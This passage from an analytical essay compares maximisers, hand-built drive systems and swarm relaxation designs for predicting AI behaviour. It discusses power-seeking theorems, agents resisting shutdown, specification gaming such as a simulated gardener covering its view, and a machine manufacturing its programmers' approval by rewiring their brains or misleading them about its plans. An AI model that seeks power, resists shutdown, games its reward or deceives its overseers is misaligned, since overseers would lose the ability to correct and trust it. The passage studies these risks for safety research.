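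Tarsney expects the prediction that agents will seek power to be more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. The prediction may be of little use in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up a lot.

An agent with several values may also pass up something useful because getting it would damage something else it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predictions based on what would be useful to an agent are therefore less reliable when the agent has many concerns, whether these are drives or terms in a utility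 function.

### Shared subgoals without maximisation

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that many other ways of choosing lead to tendencies similar to those predicted for maximisers, so building something other than a maximiser does not necessarily avoid them. They start with an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can go left and die at once or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six possible orders.

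| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Dies | Survives | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | Dies | Survives | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | Survives | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | Survives | Survives | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | Dies | 0% |
| 0, 5, 10 | Survives | Dies | 0% |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases, and so does an agent that seeks the lowest utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It is never more likely to die than to survive, and in two cases it is certain to survive. For all three agents, survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one.

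Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing retargetable if someone can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another by rearranging its settings, here the three utilities. They prove that if every arrangement that leads to death has *n* rearrangements that lead to survival, and none of these is counted twice, then at least *n* times as many arrangements lead to survival as to death. For the maximiser, *n* is 2, which matches the four arrangements that lead to survival and the two that lead to death.

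The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes maximisers, satisficers, agents that pick better options more often without always picking the best, and quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of their options. So avoiding strict maximisation is not enough to avoid the tendency. Turner and Tadepalli give an example of a rule the result does not cover, a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice whatever its settings.

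Changing a drive system's weights changes what it does, but the weights apply to actions, given the present needs and cues, rather than to outcomes. An example from another game shows why this matters. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer in a temple starts on a platform above a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the explorer will die unless the first action is down.

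If the agent gives each of the five actions a different score and takes the highest, "down" comes first in only one-fifth of the possible arrangements, and the explorer dies in the other four-fifths. If the agent instead scores what might be on the screen a thousand steps later, most arrangements lead it to go down, because a living explorer can reach far more screens than a dead one. So an agent can be retargetable because its preferences over actions can be rearranged, and still have no tendency to protect itself. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

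The delivery robot, with its fixed pressures to charge and deliver, is closer to this kind of agent. An agent that learns from drives used as rewards is closer to the other kind, because changing the rewards makes it seek different results if it learns well enough. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room of the temple, so changing its reward cannot send it elsewhere. They expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget and therefore more likely to keep their options open. Adding learning to improve a drive system may therefore bring back the behaviour that Omohundro predicted.

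Counting arrangements has a limit, which Thorstad raises against an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent gives being shut down a value of 3 and nothing else more than 2. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on. The count is informative only if the process that produced the agent was roughly as likely to produce any other arrangement. A designer who sets the weights by hand, watches the agent and corrects its faults is not choosing at random, and neither are developers who train an agent.

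Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose Dreamland over staying active. Either this is an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is proved, but how much it predicts about a particular agent depends on how the agent's makers arrived at its settings.

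### A utility function that is slightly wrong

Knowing an agent's goal ought to help most in predicting what it will do in unfamiliar situations. The visitor can predict that the driver will reach the airport from a district neither of them has seen before, where a table of the driver's past turns would be useless. For the same reason, a mistake in a utility function may show up only when the agent meets something new.

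Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has a utility function that counts only delivered parcels. There are no children on the test course, so the plan that delivers the most parcels there is also the one the makers want. In a real town, one plan delivers 100 parcels by road and another delivers 101 by driving across a playground. The maximiser would choose the playground route however many children were there, because its utility function has no term for them.

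Writers on AI risk have described much worse cases. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that a machine told to maximise human happiness might rewire people's brains to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky imagined one that had learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and filled the galaxy with tiny smiles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a system that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. In each case, the observer predicts the disaster as the visitor predicts the airport, from the agent's goal and ability.

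Thorstad accepts that simple systems behave like this on a small scale. A simulated gardener, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. But he points out that an agent can be misaligned trivially, for instance by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. It takes further argument to show that errors would be catastrophic, since the agent would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or value some other goal enough to outweigh that harm. He also thinks systems with a broad education are less likely to misread their goals. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

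That answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, given how little Zhou and Ackerman's models acted on their stated rankings. Thorstad's argument that errors shrink as training broadens is plausible, but experiments are needed to find out how large the remaining errors are.

A hand-built drive system would fail differently in the same town. It would cross the playground only if something there gave it a strong cue, because it would not search for plans that exploit gaps in its instructions. It might also get stuck behind a fence, or stop to charge because a lamp made the charger easier to see. Its mistakes would probably be simpler, mainly because it is less able to find elaborate plans. This gives some protection while the agent is simple, but a designer can learn little from it about how to make a highly capable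 agent safe.

### Many weak constraints

In the 2008 exchange about Omohundro's drives, Loosemore favoured a design meant to be both highly capable and stable. Loosemore objected that a stack of explicit goals works only when the goals are narrow, such as "Put the red pyramid on top of the green block". A goal such as "Improve yourself" is so vague that the machine could interpret it in countless ways, and everything it did afterwards would depend on which one it happened to choose.

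Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, extends the criticism to machines that reason in logical statements and maximise an expected utility function. Such a design has a single point of failure, since one faulty definition of happiness corrupts every plan. Loosemore's alternative, "swarm relaxation", is a large population of simple elements that keep adjusting their states to fit weak constraints between them. The system settles into whatever state satisfies most of the constraints reasonably well, and no single one has to hold. Its motives and its thoughts both work this way. It might calculate some utilities, but they would not determine what it does.

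For example, suppose the system considers sedating everyone to make them happy. One constraint favours the plan because sedated people report no distress. Dozens of others count against it because it uses force, people object to it, it resembles poisoning, and so on. The system rejects the plan, and would still reject it if two or three of those constraints were faulty. A maximiser whose utility function measured only reported distress would have no reason to reject it.

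In *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore (2011) explains how the process stays connected to the world and to the system's motives. Signals from the senses hold some elements fixed, and the others arrange themselves around these, as molecules gather around a seed. The motivation system provides further seeds. Loosemore argues that because so many constraints reinforce one another, a system that begins with sympathy for people will always drift back towards it and cannot develop a bizarre new motive that conflicts with most of those constraints. On the same account, random damage, such as from a cosmic ray, is as unlikely to turn such a system violent as it is to give a person a working third arm.

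Swarm relaxation resembles the drive systems in this report because many influences act on behaviour directly and none of them represents the total. But Loosemore expects many of its elements to have no clear meaning of their own, unlike those of a hand-built system, so an engineer could not predict the next action by inspecting them. In a later discussion of the paper, Loosemore accepted that nobody could prove mathematically that such a system would behave well. The system is supposed to be predictable at the level of the whole population, as the pressure of a gas is, rather than from its individual elements.

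The small drive systems that people have built lack the safety that Loosemore attributes to a great many overlapping influences, because a designer who writes six drives by hand has too few. Where need is multiplied by cue, a single cue of zero can turn a drive off completely. In Edmund, a fault in the trigger at the top of the list could keep the animal fleeing for most of its life.

In the 2014 paper, Loosemore cites human beings as evidence that the design works, counting no logical machines with general human abilities and "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation systems that have them. If people do work as Loosemore thinks, this shows that something other than an explicit maximiser can be intelligent. But as several readers replied, it does not show that such a system is safe, since some of those people are murderers.

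Loosemore conceded in 2011 that people are not safe, but attributed this to separate modules for selfishness and aggression, which evolution supplied and an engineer could leave out. Byrnes's proposal in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* similarly keeps some human drives and drops others. But once the engineer removes those modules, the world's seven billion people are no longer examples of the design. Nobody has observed a mind without them, or knows whether they can be removed without changing the rest of the mind.

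Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, had made a similar point about an early version of the idea. Wilson considered it an open question how far the brain separates motives from intellect, and noted an existing worry that unless a machine resembles people perfectly, it loses any safety the resemblance provides. Wilson preferred designs that engineers could formally verify, which would look more like ordinary software than organisms.

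Like Loosemore's design, language models spread information over a vast number of elements, most of which mean little alone. Their choices still shift when a prompt is emotional or includes irrelevant options, so having many small influences doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. This doesn't refute Loosemore's design, because language models don't settle on an answer in the way he describes.

### When the errors agree

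The argument for weak constraints depends on their errors being largely independent. A reader raised this point in the discussion of the 2014 paper and doubted that the errors were independent. Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent of one another, so an inconsistent belief can hardly survive.

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how much rests on this. Suppose a system judges a plan by averaging *n* constraints, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the average is

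√((1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) / *n*)

With 100 independent errors this comes to 0.1, a tenfold improvement on a single constraint. With a correlation of 0.25 it is about 0.51.

| Number of constraints | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Adding constraints hardly helps once their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25, the error never falls below 0.5, even with a million constraints. A real swarm would not simply take an average, but a mistake that many constraints share is hard to correct with any method of combining them.

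Loosemore's claim about damage is convincing because a cosmic ray that hits one element has no effect on the rest, so independence is a fair assumption for random damage. Mistakes in learning are a poor fit for that assumption. If a thousand constraints about human welfare all come from the same videos of contented people, they may all misjudge a sedated crowd in the same direction. The way the system settles could make this worse, since elements that adjust to their neighbours will tend to take on their errors, and constraints that reinforce one another can hold a bad state in place as firmly as a good one.

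Utility functions can benefit from averaging too. An engineer could have a hundred teams write them separately and let a maximiser use the average. If the teams made different mistakes, the average would be better than most of the individual functions. The maximiser would still look for plans that the average overrates, so it would need more accuracy than an agent that considers only a few obvious options.

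Neither design is easy to predict in unfamiliar situations. A maximiser will predictably go on pursuing its utility function, but knowing this helps only if someone has checked the function against the new situation. One can calculate how hand-built drives will respond to any particular set of cues, but someone has to think of those cues first. The evidence is weak and consists mainly of thought experiments, small simulated agents and an analogy with people. Nobody has built the swarm that Loosemore describes and tested whether its errors are independent.

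### After the agent changes itself

A drive system that cannot edit its own program is the easiest to predict. Its weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, so whatever an engineer has learned about it remains true. A maximiser with a fixed utility function is similar, but its behaviour may still change as it learns more about the world.

Bostrom predicts that a maximiser that can rewrite itself will normally protect its final goals. An agent that wants parcels delivered can expect fewer deliveries if its future self wants something else, so it has a reason to keep that goal, though it will freely improve its methods. We can make this prediction without knowing what the new program will look like.

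Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others inspect its program, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might change a goal because others want it to, or because it already wants to become, say, more compassionate. It might also delete part of its utility function to save space. For example, if storing a rule lowers utility by 1 unit, and the rule would add 50 units in a situation with a 1% chance of arising, the rule's expected benefit is only half a unit, so the agent gains by deleting it. If that situation did arise, an observer who knew the original goal might be surprised by what the agent did.

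Loosemore predicts just as definitely that a swarm relaxation system with sympathetic motives would redesign itself only in ways that preserved those motives. Humans are again the only example, and they count against the claim. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

In the 2014 paper, Loosemore goes further and predicts that even a badly designed logical machine would make itself safe. He reasons that a superintelligent machine would know its thinking is fallible, because its probabilities may be wrong and it sometimes has to cut a search short. If its programmers told it that a plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip resulted from a design error, it could not ignore them without contradicting what it knows about itself. It would resolve the contradiction by turning itself into a swarm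 relaxation system. His longer version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, more cautiously concludes that the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably) safer".

The usual reply is that a machine can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. It may accept that its programmers meant something else, but it has no reason to change if its utility function attaches no value to what they meant. One reader compared it to a machine with a fault built into its arithmetic, which would check every sum with the same faulty arithmetic and find nothing wrong. This reply seems right for an explicit maximiser, and it removes the main reason to expect such a machine to repair itself.

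Loosemore's better suggestion is to add code that compares the machine's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them without first checking whether they approved. The answer depends on how the check works. If approval is one more quantity in the utility function, manufacturing approval may be the easiest way to get it. If the program blocks every action until the programmers have approved it, that includes rewiring them. The check is then a strict priority, like those drive systems often use, and it protects people only as long as the machine cannot edit it or mislead them about its plans.

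A drive system that can edit its own weights is harder to predict than either of these, because its behaviour depends on the outside measure it uses to judge each change. Bryson could tune Edmund by trial and error because she lost nothing when an animal died. Wilson warns that nobody can find a stable motivation system for a very powerful machine this way, since a single failed trial might kill everyone.

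Among agents that can change themselves, a maximiser with a clear goal about the world therefore allows a more definite prediction than an agent with hand-built drives, namely that it will usually keep its goal. This prediction rests almost entirely on reasoning about ideal agents, and it is not reassuring, because the maximiser would keep a mistaken goal too. Keeping the weights or the utility function out of the agent's reach is a better-supported way for its makers to be sure of its motives next year.
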